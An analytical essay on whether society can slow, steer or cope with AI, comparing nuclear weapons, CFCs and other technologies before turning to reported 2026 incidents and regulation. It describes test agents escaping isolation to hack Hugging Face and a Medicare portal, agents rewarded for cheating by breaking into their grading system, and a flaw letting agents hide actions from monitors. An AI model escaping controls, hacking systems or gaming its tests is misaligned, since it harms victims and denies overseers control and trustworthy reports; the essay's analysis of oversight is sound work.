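The atomic bomb was first used three weeks after its first test, before anyone had brought it under control. In 1963 President Kennedy feared that as many as 25 countries might have nuclear weapons in the 1970s, but only nine have them today. In Verfassungsblog's *Paths Untaken* (2022), the legal scholar Matthijs Maas notes that states abandoned most of the 31 to 38 nuclear weapons programmes they had considered or begun. The number of warheads has fallen from about 70,000 in 1986 to about 12,000, and no country has used one in war since 1945.

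Part of this record is due to luck. In 1961 an American bomber broke up over North Carolina and dropped two hydrogen bombs, one of which came close to exploding. In 1962, during the Cuban Missile Crisis, a Soviet submarine captain reportedly wanted to fire a nuclear torpedo at American ships until a fellow officer, Vasili Arkhipov, talked him out of it. In 1983 Stanislav Petrov, a Soviet officer on duty at a warning centre, correctly judged that a report of incoming American missiles was a false alarm.

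Eighty-one years without nuclear war is weaker evidence of safety than it sounds. If the risk were 1% a year, the chance of avoiding nuclear war for that long would be 44% (0.99^81). At 3% a year, it would be about 8%. The record is therefore evidence against a high annual risk, but hardly any evidence against a 1% risk, which would make nuclear war more likely than not over a century.

### How the cases compare

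The table sets these five cases beside the three failures and AI. The entries are rough, and several could be argued either way.

| Technology | How soon and visibly harm appears | Producers | Substitute | Military or commercial value | Can people undo the damage? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CFCs | Slowly, and only to instruments | A small number of chemical companies | Yes, within a few years | Moderate | Mostly, over about 80 years |
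| Thalidomide | Within months, plainly | One company and its licensees | Yes, other sedatives | Small | No, but sales can stop at once |
| Recombinant DNA | No serious accident known | Few laboratories in 1975 | Partly, safer experiments | Small in 1975, large later | Not if a dangerous organism spreads |
| Cars and airliners | At once, plainly | Dozens of makers, millions of drivers | Partly, trains | Very large | No, but designs can change |
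| Nuclear weapons | At once, if used | Nine states | Partly, alliances and ordinary weapons | Very large | No |
| Leaded petrol | Slowly, hard to detect | A small number of additive makers | Yes, at a higher price | Large | Only partly |
| Asbestos | After decades | Many mines and factories | For most uses by the 1970s | Moderate | No, and it remains in buildings |
| Cigarettes | After decades | A small number of large companies | None good until the 1970s | Large | Partly, by quitting |
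| AI | Sometimes at once, sometimes slowly or too late | A few leaders, many followers | Partly, narrower AI | Very large | Sometimes |

No single feature separates the successes from the failures. Leaded petrol had a substitute from the start, a few companies dominated the cigarette trade, and CFCs did their damage slowly and out of sight. But a technology's value does predict what kind of control to expect. Society gave up thalidomide and CFCs, which it could easily replace, but kept cars and airliners, whose use grew while engineers made them safer. Nuclear states kept their weapons and tried to stop others from getting them. If AI is at least as valuable as cars, these precedents suggest that steering and coping are much more likely than slowing.

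### Where AI fits

Many AI failures would be quick and obvious. If an AI agent deletes a company's files, the victim is clear and there is usually a log that investigators can study, like a plane's flight recorder. Other harms, such as the loss of human skills, would build up slowly, as the harm from lead did, and proving that AI had caused them would take years. The most worrying kind of system would behave well in every test and misbehave only when nobody could stop it. Visible failures therefore help people deal with ordinary accidents, but they are less useful for deciding whether to slow AI development, because that decision would have to come before the worst harm.

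Small disasters could still change minds. AI Impacts notes that opponents of nuclear power still cite the Fukushima accident, and that people who object to risky medical experiments cite the Tuskegee study, in which American officials left black men with syphilis untreated. But people do not always draw the most useful lesson. Chernobyl was a good argument for better reactors, but much of the public took it as a reason to have no reactors at all. An AI accident might similarly lead to a ban when better design would do more good, or to a minor safety rule when a ban was needed.

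The small number of leading developers makes AI easier to slow. AI Impacts expects the experience with nuclear power to apply better to AI if powerful systems need large facilities and equipment that governments can track. But inspectors can recognise a nuclear power station early in its construction, whereas a data centre that is training a dangerous model may look like one that is updating a search engine. *Muddling Along Is More Likely Than Dystopia* argues that regulation can prevent innovation much more easily than proliferation, because copying a proven design takes less skill than inventing it. If so, governments have their best chance before a dangerous system exists, because afterwards they would have to deal with many owners instead of a few.

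Whether AGI has a substitute depends on the purpose. A hospital that wants to read X-rays doesn't need AGI, so narrower systems could deliver many of the benefits at less risk. Steering would mean favouring those systems, much as the Montreal Protocol favoured other refrigerants over CFCs. But an employer who wants to replace an entire office staff needs the generality that makes AGI dangerous. Substitutes can also bring problems of their own, as the greenhouse gases that replaced CFCs did.

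AI's value is the main reason to doubt that anyone will slow it. Maas notes that states and companies found it easier to abandon projects that were long and uncertain and would not be profitable until they were finished, especially if one institution controlled the work or the public disliked it. AI has these features weakly or not at all. Each new model can earn money, and several companies and countries are competing. Value is much less of an obstacle to steering AI or coping with it, since airlines compete hard and still buy safer planes.

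### Does the prize make a race inevitable?

Grace doubts that a valuable technology must lead to an arms race. In one of her simple games, two players decide whether to build AI. Building costs one unit. If anyone builds, there is a probability p that both players lose everything, which is ten units each. If they survive and only one has built, the builder takes the other's ten units. The expected results for a player are:

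- both hold back: 0
- build alone: −10p + 10(1 − p) − 1 = 9 − 20p
- both build: −10p − 1
- hold back while the rival builds: −10

Grace uses p = 50%. Building alone is then worth −1, worse than the zero from mutual restraint, while joining a rival who builds is worth −6, better than the −10 from holding back. Each player should therefore do whatever the other does. By the same formulas, building alone is better than mutual restraint only if p is below 45%, and joining a rival who builds is better than holding back if p is below 90%.

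These results support both sides. A player who puts the risk at 5 to 10%, the range of the median estimates in the surveys of AI researchers, would race. But in the game, extinction is no worse than losing to a rival. If it is ten times as bad, with a value of −100, building alone is worthwhile only when the risk is below about 8%. Many of the same researchers should then hold back if they trusted their rivals to do so. If they did not, racing would still be the better choice at any risk up to 90%, because the rival would already have exposed everyone to the danger. (This assumes that a second builder adds no danger, which is doubtful.) Slowing AI would therefore depend heavily on whether rivals can check what each other is doing.

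Grace admits that such models are crude. In a more detailed one, she finds a case where a careful developer does best by putting all its effort into safety, even though unaligned AGI has only a 7% chance of causing doom. In this case, half the benefit of the developer's safety work reaches its reckless rival, and making the rival safer is worth more than the lost chance of winning.

### Can people undo the damage?

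A company can withdraw a bad AI model within hours, whereas CFCs, according to UNEP, stay in the atmosphere for decades after a ban. In this respect, AI seems to be one of the easier technologies to manage, unless outsiders have copied the model or people have come to depend on it.

AI Impacts points out that the risks of most past technologies grew with the amount in use, so two power stations were about twice as dangerous as one. If a single AI system could endanger the world, even a safety record as good as nuclear power's would not be enough.

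AI resembles airliners in its everyday failures, and there are good reasons to expect people to cope with those. Nuclear weapons are the closest precedent for slowing AI development, but AI is easier to copy and is profitable long before it is dangerous. No technology that was successfully controlled combined such high profits and rapid improvement with the potential to do its worst damage in one accident.

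### Technologies that people held back

A larger set of cases, less familiar than the five famous ones, offers more hope that a technology can be slowed. Grace lists valuable technologies whose progress or use seems much slower than it could be because of worries about safety or ethics. They include nuclear power, genetically modified food, human cloning and geoengineering (deliberately altering the climate). Countries with very different cultures have avoided human cloning without an explicit agreement. She thinks economic forces are weaker than people believe and deliberate caution is common.

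AI Impacts' *Resisted Technological Temptations Project* studies the question case by case. It collects situations in which someone could have expected to gain a lot from a technology but held back because of harms that would fall on others. The researcher Jeffrey Heninger has examined three:

- Geoengineering could be worth $1 trillion to $10 trillion a year by limiting global warming, at about a thousandth of the cost. Opposition from climate scientists and activists has prevented most of the research.
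- Nuclear power is banned in Italy, and in the United States safety rules have made plants about ten times as expensive to build.
- Vaccine trials that deliberately infect volunteers might have brought covid vaccines forward by more than a month and saved many thousands of lives. The first such trial for a covid vaccine came only after regulators had approved several vaccines.

AI Impacts concludes that social norms can hold back even very valuable technologies, especially when enforceable rules support them. Restrictions on use can also slow development. American nuclear plants were becoming cheaper as companies built more of them, until regulation and public opposition from about 1970 reduced construction and what companies learned from it. Restricting the use of AI would slow its development less if developers can improve it inside their own laboratories. Norms may also depend on a few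 people. After the editor of a major climate journal broke the taboo on geoengineering, the number of papers on the subject rose more than twentyfold.

However, these examples are evidence that society can block technologies, but they do not show that it chooses wisely which ones to block. If Heninger's estimates are right, many people died because of caution about vaccine trials, and coal continued to kill people whom nuclear power might have saved. Still, a society that blocks useful technologies may also block dangerous ones.

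It is also unclear whether those who held back had much to gain by going ahead, which AI Impacts calls the biggest reason for doubting its own cases. An earlier vaccine would mostly have benefited the public, and the manufacturers might have earned little extra from it. AI companies expect to keep much more of the value they create, and Microsoft had already invested $10 billion in OpenAI by early 2023.

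Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of DeepMind, argues the opposite in *The Coming Wave* (2023): technologies as general as AI spread by default, and refusing them is not an option. *Efficacy of AI activism* responds to him with six cases, and estimates that protests raised the chance of national CFC bans in the late 1970s by 5 to 25 percentage points. The author, who has taken part in protests against AI, spent only a few hours on each case, so the estimates are little more than educated guesses.

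One critic of that essay objected that none of the six cases involved companies prepared to spend tens of billions of dollars on lobbying, and that policymakers see AI as more like railways than CFCs. The author replied that other industries also had a lot to lose. German energy companies, for example, stood to gain about €73 billion from a 2010 law extending the life of their nuclear plants, but the government reversed it after Fukushima. This is a fair answer about money, but a weaker one about rivalry between states, because Germany could close reactors without fearing that China would gain a decisive military advantage. Another commenter pointed out that people used CFCs, nuclear weapons and modified crops before restricting them, and that waiting until AGI is in use might be too late.

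### What can a list of cases prove?

A few good examples of restraint refute the claim that nobody can ever stop a valuable technology, but we cannot tell from them how often people succeed, because they are not a random sample. AI Impacts finds its cases by brainstorming, asking around and reading, and it looks only for instances of restraint. Its *Incentivized technologies not pursued* also lists CFCs, land mines and airships as plausible cases that the project had not investigated.

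Maas thinks people underestimate restraint because they forget technologies that nobody built. Few remember that the physicist Edward Teller planned a bomb 670,000 times as powerful as the one dropped on Hiroshima, or that three countries abandoned weapons designed to scatter radioactive dust. When people do hear of such projects, they tend to assume the technology would never have worked.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that society controlled 60 of 100 dangerous technologies, and that people remember one in ten of the successes but half of the failures. They would remember 6 successes and 20 failures, and would estimate the success rate at 23%, when it was actually 60%.

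The bias can also run the other way, because counting useless projects that were abandoned as examples of restraint makes society look wiser than it was. Maas accepts that genuine concern about risk explains only a few of his cases, and that cost, doubts about whether a technology would work, and political infighting explain many. Nuclear-powered aircraft were dangerous, but they were also expensive and states could do without them. Telling these motives apart takes a detailed history of each decision, and nobody has yet written one for most of the cases on these lists.

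The table of features has a similar weakness. Five features with two values each can combine in 32 ways, and eight past cases can cover at most eight of them. With so few cases, one can explain almost any outcome afterwards by picking a convenient feature. The table is useful for suggesting which obstacles AI faces, but not for estimating how likely society is to overcome them.

No history of dangerous technologies can include human extinction, however high the risk was, because nobody would be left to write it. Some philosophers conclude that humanity's survival so far is weak evidence about how dangerous its technologies were. Others reply that survival is more likely if the dangers were small, so it is still some evidence that they were. Near misses are better evidence because people survive to record them whether or not the danger was great. Several nuclear near misses are on record,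 and in at least two the outcome depended on one officer's judgement.

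## How well have companies and governments controlled AI so far?

The record of controlling AI is short, but companies and governments have published much of the evidence within months of the events. The damage has been small so far, though the people responsible have often noticed it late. Governments have passed laws to steer AI, but most of the powers in those laws are new or not yet in force. The only slowdowns have been voluntary, and most lasted a few weeks.

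### Coping: the attack on Hugging Face

Hugging Face is a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its AI agents, which carry out long tasks on their own, could find and exploit security flaws. The agents had fewer safeguards than OpenAI's products, but they were supposed to work separately and without internet access. OpenAI admits in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) that they got around both restrictions and broke into Hugging Face from 11 to 13 July while looking for ways to pass the tests. They ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and downloaded four private code repositories, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026).

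OpenAI had several chances to prevent this. In late May, one of its teams saw an agent using an improvised message board and other agents reaching the internet. On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alarm, but the staff on call decided the tests could continue. Early in July, the agents overloaded a shared service until it failed. Security staff rebuilt it without understanding what the agents had been using it for, and the tests resumed. By 8 July, the agents were back on the internet.

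Hugging Face itself caught and contained the attack. It disclosed the break-in on 16 July and reported it to the police without knowing who was responsible (The Record, *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*). OpenAI noticed suspicious activity in its own systems on 19 July and began stopping the tests. It identified its agents as the attackers on 20 July and said so publicly the next day.

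The response came nearly eight weeks after the first observations in late May, 22 days after the alarm in June, and three days after Hugging Face's announcement. The 22 days are the fairest measure of the delay, because the June alarm reached people who could have stopped the tests. Hugging Face's own defences worked sooner, but they protected only Hugging Face, and the agents went on to break into OpenAI's internal systems.

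OpenAI already used automated monitors to read its models' written reasoning during many training runs, but it did not run them on these tests. When it later ran its current monitors on the records, it concluded that they would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. This is the company's own estimate, made in hindsight. If it is right, the attack happened because OpenAI had not applied a known precaution widely enough, which is easier to correct than a problem that nobody knows how to solve.

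### Coping: the Medicare files

Early on 19 June in Australia (18 June in the United States), a second OpenAI agent, asked to research medical spending, broke into a statistics portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The agent retrieved some non-public data, but OpenAI found no evidence that it had accessed patients' records. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* reconstructs the response from almost a hundred pages of official emails and text messages.

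OpenAI's security team had recorded the breach by 12 August, during a review of past activity that followed the Hugging Face attack. It emailed the Australian government on 10 September, at an address meant for tip-offs from the public. Officials at Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, read the email a day and a half later. They confirmed the flaw on 15 September and took the portal offline that evening. The prime minister's office heard about it on 19 September.

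The table compares the delays, using Australian dates for Medicare. In the table, the first effective measure is OpenAI's decision to stop the tests in the Hugging Face case and the closure of the portal in the Medicare case.

| Delay | Hugging Face | Medicare |
|---|---|---|
| From OpenAI's first recorded warning to the first effective measure | Nearly 8 weeks | 34 days |
| From the break-in to the first effective measure | 8 days | 88 days |
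| From OpenAI's discovery of its role to telling the victim | About a day | 29 days |

The Medicare portal was closed 34 days after OpenAI discovered the breach. OpenAI was responsible for 29 of those days and the Australian government for five. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, apologised to an Australian parliamentary inquiry on 6 October. He said the company had wanted to establish more of the facts first, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*. He also agreed that Australia might never have discovered the breach without the email.

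One possible reason for the difference is that the Hugging Face incident threatened OpenAI itself. The same agents gained control of part of its cloud infrastructure and read 956 stored secrets, such as passwords for internal systems. The Medicare breach mainly affected others, and companies have more reason to act quickly on harm to themselves. But two incidents are too few to establish the pattern. The Medicare breach was also smaller, and OpenAI had to find it among billions of old records, which could also explain the difference.

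OpenAI's rules now require a faster response. When its monitors raise the most serious kind of alarm, staff must pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. Under that rule, the June alarm should have stopped the tests the same day. Kwon also said in KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’* that the company told the government of New South Wales about another break-in within 48 hours. That one prompt report is encouraging, but OpenAI made it a week before Kwon faced the inquiry, when it had a strong incentive to behave well.

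Outsiders have been able to check only part of this. OpenAI asked METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, to investigate the July attack, but only from 7 to 13 July, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). So their investigation left out the missed warnings of May and June. In October, the two organisations reported further weaknesses in OpenAI's systems, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from the monitors. OpenAI said it had repaired every weakness affecting the safeguards on its products, but METR and Redwood had not verified the repairs, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

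Society has coped well with the AI accidents it has found, but nobody knows how many it has also missed. OpenAI has told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents, and other companies have had similar problems. Anthropic disclosed in July that its models had hacked three companies during tests, though it searched hundreds of millions of records without finding a breach of an Australian government website. Henna Virkkunen, the European commissioner for technology, complained in ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026) that Brussels had learned of some incidents from the press and that the companies sometimes don't know what their agents are doing.

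### Slowing: pauses and withheld releases

OpenAI responded to the summer's events by holding back some of its own work:

| What OpenAI held back | For how long | Stated reason |
|---|---|---|
| Training by reward of its latest models meant for release | Two weeks in the summer | The Hugging Face attack and Astra's possible dangers |
| Its largest planned training run of this kind | Until 28 August | Unfinished security and alignment work |
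| Parts of the development and release of a model called Astra | From 7 August to about 1 September | Astra's ability to carry out cyberattacks |
| Training of its most capable models | 11 days, to 1 October | An agent had reached the internet during training |
| Public release of GPT-6.1 Astra | No date given | The model did not reliably stay within its authorised tasks |

The decision on Astra is the most impressive, because Astra had not attacked anyone. OpenAI's safety policy, first published in 2023, required stronger safeguards for a model that might be able to break into well-protected systems without human help. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) suggests that the decision may have been the first time a leading laboratory committed to slowing work on one of its models because of its cyberattack abilities. The following month, OpenAI shelved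 the October release of Astra's successor after internal safety tests, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (2026), which cites the Wall Street Journal.

These decisions cost money. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes "great cost and delays to frontier research" and estimates that the company's new monitoring adds about 20% to the computing used by the work it monitors. Experts consulted for Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) estimated that the computing used to investigate the July attack cost $4 million to $15 million. By October OpenAI was spending more than $500,000 a day on reviewing its agents' past behaviour, a rate of over $180 million a year.

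But the pauses hardly changed how fast AI was advancing. The two-week and 11-day pauses add up to 25 days. If OpenAI had stopped all its work for that long, and capability doubles every four months, its models would be about 13% less capable at a given date than without the pauses (1 − 2^(−25/122) ≈ 0.13). The true effect was probably smaller, because OpenAI continued other research and some smaller training runs. Withholding a finished model from the public slows progress even less if the company can still use it internally.

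Anthropic had meanwhile weakened its commitment to slow down. It had once promised in its safety policy to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. In February 2026 it removed that promise and would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors, Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026). In August, while OpenAI was pausing, Anthropic said that its most capable models would not need a pause if it followed the safeguards in a 186-page report, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). However, Anthropic disclosed in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had stopped outside cyberattack tests and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks.

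Anthropic's new policy makes sense in Grace's model of an arms race, where building AI can be better than holding back alone while a rival builds it. The old promise to pause applied whatever competitors did, but the new one can excuse Anthropic from pausing because of competition, which is the pressure such a promise most needs to withstand. OpenAI's conduct shows that a company can pause without such a promise. Both companies were preparing to sell shares to the public at the time, so they had commercial reasons both to look responsible and to release new models quickly.

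Governments have done even less to slow AI. In May 2026 the Trump administration was considering a rule requiring developers to get official clearance before releasing certain powerful models. A White House adviser compared the idea to the FDA's review of drugs, according to Mondaq's *How AI Governance Is Being Built In Real Time*. In September the White House reached a voluntary accord with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. The companies agreed to internal controls and outside auditors, but no court can enforce the agreement. Several bills in Congress would create ways to suspend or shut down dangerous systems. None had become law by late November, according to *United States*, lawyer Jonathan Tam's overview of the new American rules.

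International agreement is at an even earlier stage. Axios reported in *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026) that the two governments had agreed in September to open a channel for discussing AI incidents and to hold regular talks. Such a channel could prevent a dangerous misunderstanding if one country's AI agents attacked the other's computers. It does not limit what either country builds or let either inspect the other's laboratories, which an agreement to slow down would probably require.

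### Steering: what companies train their models to do

Companies steer AI mainly through training, which sometimes teaches models to behave in ways the companies don't want. After the July attack, OpenAI discovered that it had rewarded some agents for cheating, behaviour it later had to contain. In one case, an agent told to recreate a piece of software broke into its testing system, copied the original and received a high score. During one training run, agents increasingly looked for weaknesses in their surroundings, and the rewards may have encouraged this.

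Astra's training went better. OpenAI gave it and an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, very hard tasks and a chance to attack the surrounding security systems instead. Without the safeguards OpenAI uses in its products, the earlier model tried to attack them in 56% of the tests and Astra in none, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026). Astra also refused 91.5% of attempts to trick it into helping with cyberattacks, compared with 59% for the earlier model. OpenAI gave only a small group of testers access to Astra's most advanced cyber abilities.

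These are the company's own tests, and the July attack had inspired one of them, so they may reveal little about problems nobody has seen yet. A model might also behave well because it recognises a test. OpenAI's decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra suggests that good behaviour in one model does not guarantee it in the next. However, the company's tests revealed the problem before the model reached the public.

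### Steering: the European Union's AI Act

The EU's AI Act is the most ambitious attempt to control AI by law. The European Commission's April 2021 draft covered systems built for specific purposes, such as predicting whether an offender will reoffend. Verfassungsblog's *The EU's Pacing Problem* (2023) points out that the draft did not define general-purpose AI. ChatGPT appeared nineteen months after the draft, and legislators were still arguing about how to regulate general-purpose models in the last weeks of negotiation in December 2023.

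The EU's AI Act entered into force on 1 August 2024, and its duties were to begin in stages, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus delays key deadlines, introduces new rules*. Makers of general-purpose models had to comply from August 2025, but the European Commission could not enforce their duties until 2 August 2026. That was more than five years after the Act was proposed and three weeks after OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face.

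Duties for "high-risk" systems, such as those used in hiring, education and policing, were supposed to start the same day. Six days before the deadline, a set of amendments called the Digital Omnibus on AI postponed them. The duties now begin on 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and on 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that have their own safety laws, according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026).

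The EU took more than three years to pass the original AI Act. Postponing the high-risk duties took eight months, from the Commission's proposal in November 2025 to the amendments' entry into force, according to the dates in White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. The amendments were much narrower than the Act, but they show that the EU can legislate quickly when governments want it to.

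The delay gives companies another sixteen months to show that, for example, a system for choosing employees meets the Act's standards. It doesn't postpone the rules on the most powerful general-purpose models, which matter more for catastrophic risks. The amendments also gave the Commission's AI Office a larger role in enforcement and banned more uses of AI, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). From 2 December 2026, the new bans cover AI-generated intimate imagery and child sexual abuse material, as The National Law Review explains in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

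The July attack gave the Commission an early chance to use its new powers. OpenAI and Anthropic had told officials about their main incidents before announcing them, according to The Indian Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*. In the autumn, the Commission sent requests for information to more than 30 AI companies. On 6 November it asked OpenAI and Anthropic how many incidents had happened and which had affected Europe. Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes*, published on 4 December, reports that the Commission was planning formal proceedings against both companies, which might start that month or not until January.

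If the Commission finds that safeguards were inadequate, it can fine a company up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual sales, whichever is greater, according to cash.ch's *Brüssel fordert Infos von OpenAI und Anthropic wegen KI-Angriffen*. The companies may have a defence, because some lawyers believe the Act covers only models already on the market, and the agents that attacked Hugging Face were part of a test. A Commission official responds in Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* that the Act applies once a model escapes its test and affects the European market. If the courts disagree with the official, Europe's main AI law will not cover accidents in tests of unreleased models.

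The Commission also depends on what the companies tell it. According to a summary of an open letter to European leaders in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026), the most demanding duties depend on developers' own declarations. The signatories, who include the AI researcher Stuart Russell, want the EU to be able to check these declarations itself. They also urge it to use its full powers if necessary, up to removing a model from the market.

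### Steering: American states and Australia

American states have regulated AI more actively than Congress. California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, requires large developers to publish their plans for managing serious risks and to report critical safety incidents. The fine for a violation can reach $1 million, according to Mondaq's *U.S. Artificial Intelligence Law Update*. OpenAI was spending that much every two days on reviewing its agents' behaviour, so the fine alone would not deter it, though bad publicity and lawsuits might.

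New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Illinois will go further by requiring annual independent audits from 2028, which would address the problem of companies assessing themselves. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes all three states' laws as concerned with transparency, safety plans and incident reporting. They may make developers more careful, but they are not designed to slow development. President Trump wants to override state AI laws that conflict with his preference for light regulation, and in December 2025 he ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge them. The state laws stand unless a court or Congress decides otherwise.

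Voters could change this. Democrats won majorities in both houses of Congress in November 2026, after candidates from both parties had campaigned on worries about jobs, electricity bills and children's use of chatbots. WilmerHale's *The 2026 Midterms And AI* (2026) predicts more hearings and subpoenas about how companies test their models. But hearings don't create laws by themselves, and the concerns that won votes were mostly about the effects of existing AI, which have little directly to do with escaped agents.

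Australia has changed direction more clearly. In December 2025 its government abandoned a plan for mandatory rules on high-risk AI and chose to rely on existing laws. IDM's *AI Safety Takes Backseat in National Plan* reported that the new AI Safety Institute could give advice but had no legal powers. In July 2026 the prime minister announced that he would seek national AI standards after all. The Medicare breach seems to have made the plans tougher, but it can't have caused the change, because nobody told him about it until two months after the announcement.

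On 10 November the Australian government accepted all 18 recommendations of a review it had ordered after the breach. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* describes plans for a regulator that could penalise companies for refusing independent checks or failing to report incidents quickly. The review also suggested making it a crime for developers not to take reasonable steps to prevent their models from doing harm. The government had a detailed plan two months after the first notification, but it will not introduce the law until 2027. The police have not investigated OpenAI, on the grounds that nobody has formally reported a crime.

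### The hopeful reading

An optimist can point out that warnings led to costly action within weeks. OpenAI paused training, delayed a valuable product and shelved its successor, although no law required it to. Australia planned a regulator within two months of learning of a breach that harmed no patients. These responses were much faster than Britain's response to asbestos, which came 86 years after the first suspicions.

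That comparison makes AI look better controlled than it is, because it sets one company's temporary measures beside national laws that greatly reduced exposure. A closer parallel is the Ethyl Corporation, which suspended sales of leaded petrol within months of the first factory deaths, then resumed them and continued for decades. An early pause is therefore weak evidence of what a company will do once public attention fades.

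With invented numbers, suppose that a company would pause after an embarrassing accident with a probability of 90% if society were on course to control AI, and 60% if it were not. Someone who gave good control a 30% chance before the pause should then raise it to about 39%:

0.3 × 0.9 / (0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.6) ≈ 0.39

To justify a larger change of mind, the optimist would need examples of restraint that a careless company would be unlikely to show. The delay to Astra is the best example so far, because it followed a written policy and came before the model had done any harm. The evidence would be stronger if OpenAI had held back a model for many months while a rival took its customers, or if outside inspectors had confirmed that its safeguards worked. The optimist would also need to show that companies now detect their agents' break-ins before the victims do, and report them promptly even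 when nobody else would have found out.

### The pessimistic reading

A pessimist would answer that the companies' restraint was voluntary and reversible, and that it came after the harm. The first objection is largely true. OpenAI decided when to pause, what the pause covered and when its new safeguards were good enough to resume. Anthropic rewrote its promise when it no longer suited the company's position in the race, and the White House accord leaves companies free to rewrite theirs.

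The objection that the pause was reversible is weaker. A pause to repair a fault should end once the fault is repaired, and OpenAI resumed training in October with internet access blocked and several newly discovered flaws fixed. To cite the restart as evidence of failure, a pessimist would need to show that the repairs were inadequate or that OpenAI resumed before meeting its own conditions. The unverified repairs that METR and Redwood described are a reason for concern, but they don't prove either point.

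The Hugging Face pause came after the harm, but OpenAI delayed Astra and shelved its successor before either model had hurt anybody. A pessimist could reply that OpenAI might have released both if the July attack had not frightened it and attracted regulators' attention. That is possible, and it would mean that companies need an accident before they take their own policies seriously. To support this claim, the pessimist would need cases from before July in which a company's tests called for a delay and the company went ahead anyway.

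Pessimists also have to explain why voluntary restraint will matter just as much under the new laws. The postponed European duties show how easily a legislature can give way, and the Commission had not opened formal proceedings almost five months after the attack on Hugging Face. But the Commission's powers were only four months old, New York's law had not yet taken effect, and Illinois's audits had not begun. The case for pessimism would be stronger if regulators knew about a serious violation and left it unpunished, or if lawmakers weakened an audit requirement just before it took effect.

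## Can someone who doubts society's capacity consistently build AI, or ask governments to regulate it?

Some people who doubt that society can control AI are building it, and others spend their careers asking governments they consider weak to stop it. Both groups seem to act against their own beliefs. Building powerful AI looks reckless if society can't handle it, and campaigning for governments to stop it seems futile if they are too slow or divided to act.

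Expecting society to fail to control AI doesn't settle whether a person should build it or campaign for regulation. A surgeon can reasonably operate on a patient who will probably die, as long as the operation improves the patient's chances. Builders and campaigners are inconsistent only if their own beliefs imply that their actions make the outcome worse than the alternatives would.

### "Others will build it anyway"

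Amodei, the most prominent developer with such doubts, wrote in *The Adolescence of Technology* in January 2026 that humanity was about to receive almost unimaginable power, and that it was "deeply unclear" whether its institutions were mature enough to use that power. He thought that AI might be smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields in as little as one or two years. His pessimism was conditional, since he thought the odds were good if people acted decisively. Quartz read the essay partly as a positioning statement by the head of a company competing to build advanced AI.

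His defence is that if one company does not build powerful AI, others will do so "nearly as fast". If every company in the democracies stopped, authoritarian countries would carry on. The technology is so valuable, he argued, that people find it very difficult to impose any restraint on it at all. To justify building, this argument needs four premises:

1. Others would build powerful AI at about the same time without this developer.
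2. A careful developer makes the outcome safer, even though its rivals are building AI too.
3. Its presence doesn't speed up the race enough to cancel that benefit.
4. It stays careful under competition.

Suppose others would build powerful AI without the developer with a probability q, and that the risk of catastrophe would then be r. If the developer joins, the risk is s. Joining lowers the risk only if

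s < q × r

If r is 25% and the careful developer would bring the risk down to 20%, joining helps only if q is above 80%. If q is 60%, staying out gives a risk of 15%, and joining raises it to 20%. (This ignores the benefits of AI, which would make a developer more willing to join.)

A single company deciding today has strong reason to think that others would build AI if it didn't. According to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), Amodei says the leading American laboratories are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese models. Google released four new models between mid-October and 18 November, while Anthropic was postponing the training of its next model.

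The premise that others would build AI anyway is much weaker for all the companies together. Each of five companies can truthfully say that the other four would carry on, yet all five could stop if they agreed to. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) reports that Elon Musk has also indicated that he joined the race because it would happen without him. If several leaders are building mainly because the others are, an agreement could remove that reason for all of them at once.

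How long a halt would last depends on who joins it. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. If China paused too, but nobody enforced the halt elsewhere, the next developer would probably need a couple of years to catch up. Amodei also claims that powerful AI was probably inevitable from the invention of the transistor. Even if he is right, a technology that is inevitable over a century can still be delayed by a decade. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) argues that nothing about AI's future is inevitable, because regulation changes which uses of a technology make money.

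### Does a careful developer help?

*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, November 2026) explains how a careful company could make its rivals safer, a process Amodei calls the "Race to the Top". The company publishes its safety methods, and others adopt them. Its good practices also attract staff. When new employees chose Anthropic because of a responsible practice, Amodei asks them to give that reason to the companies they turned down. He says that after a few do, those companies almost always become more interested in the practice.

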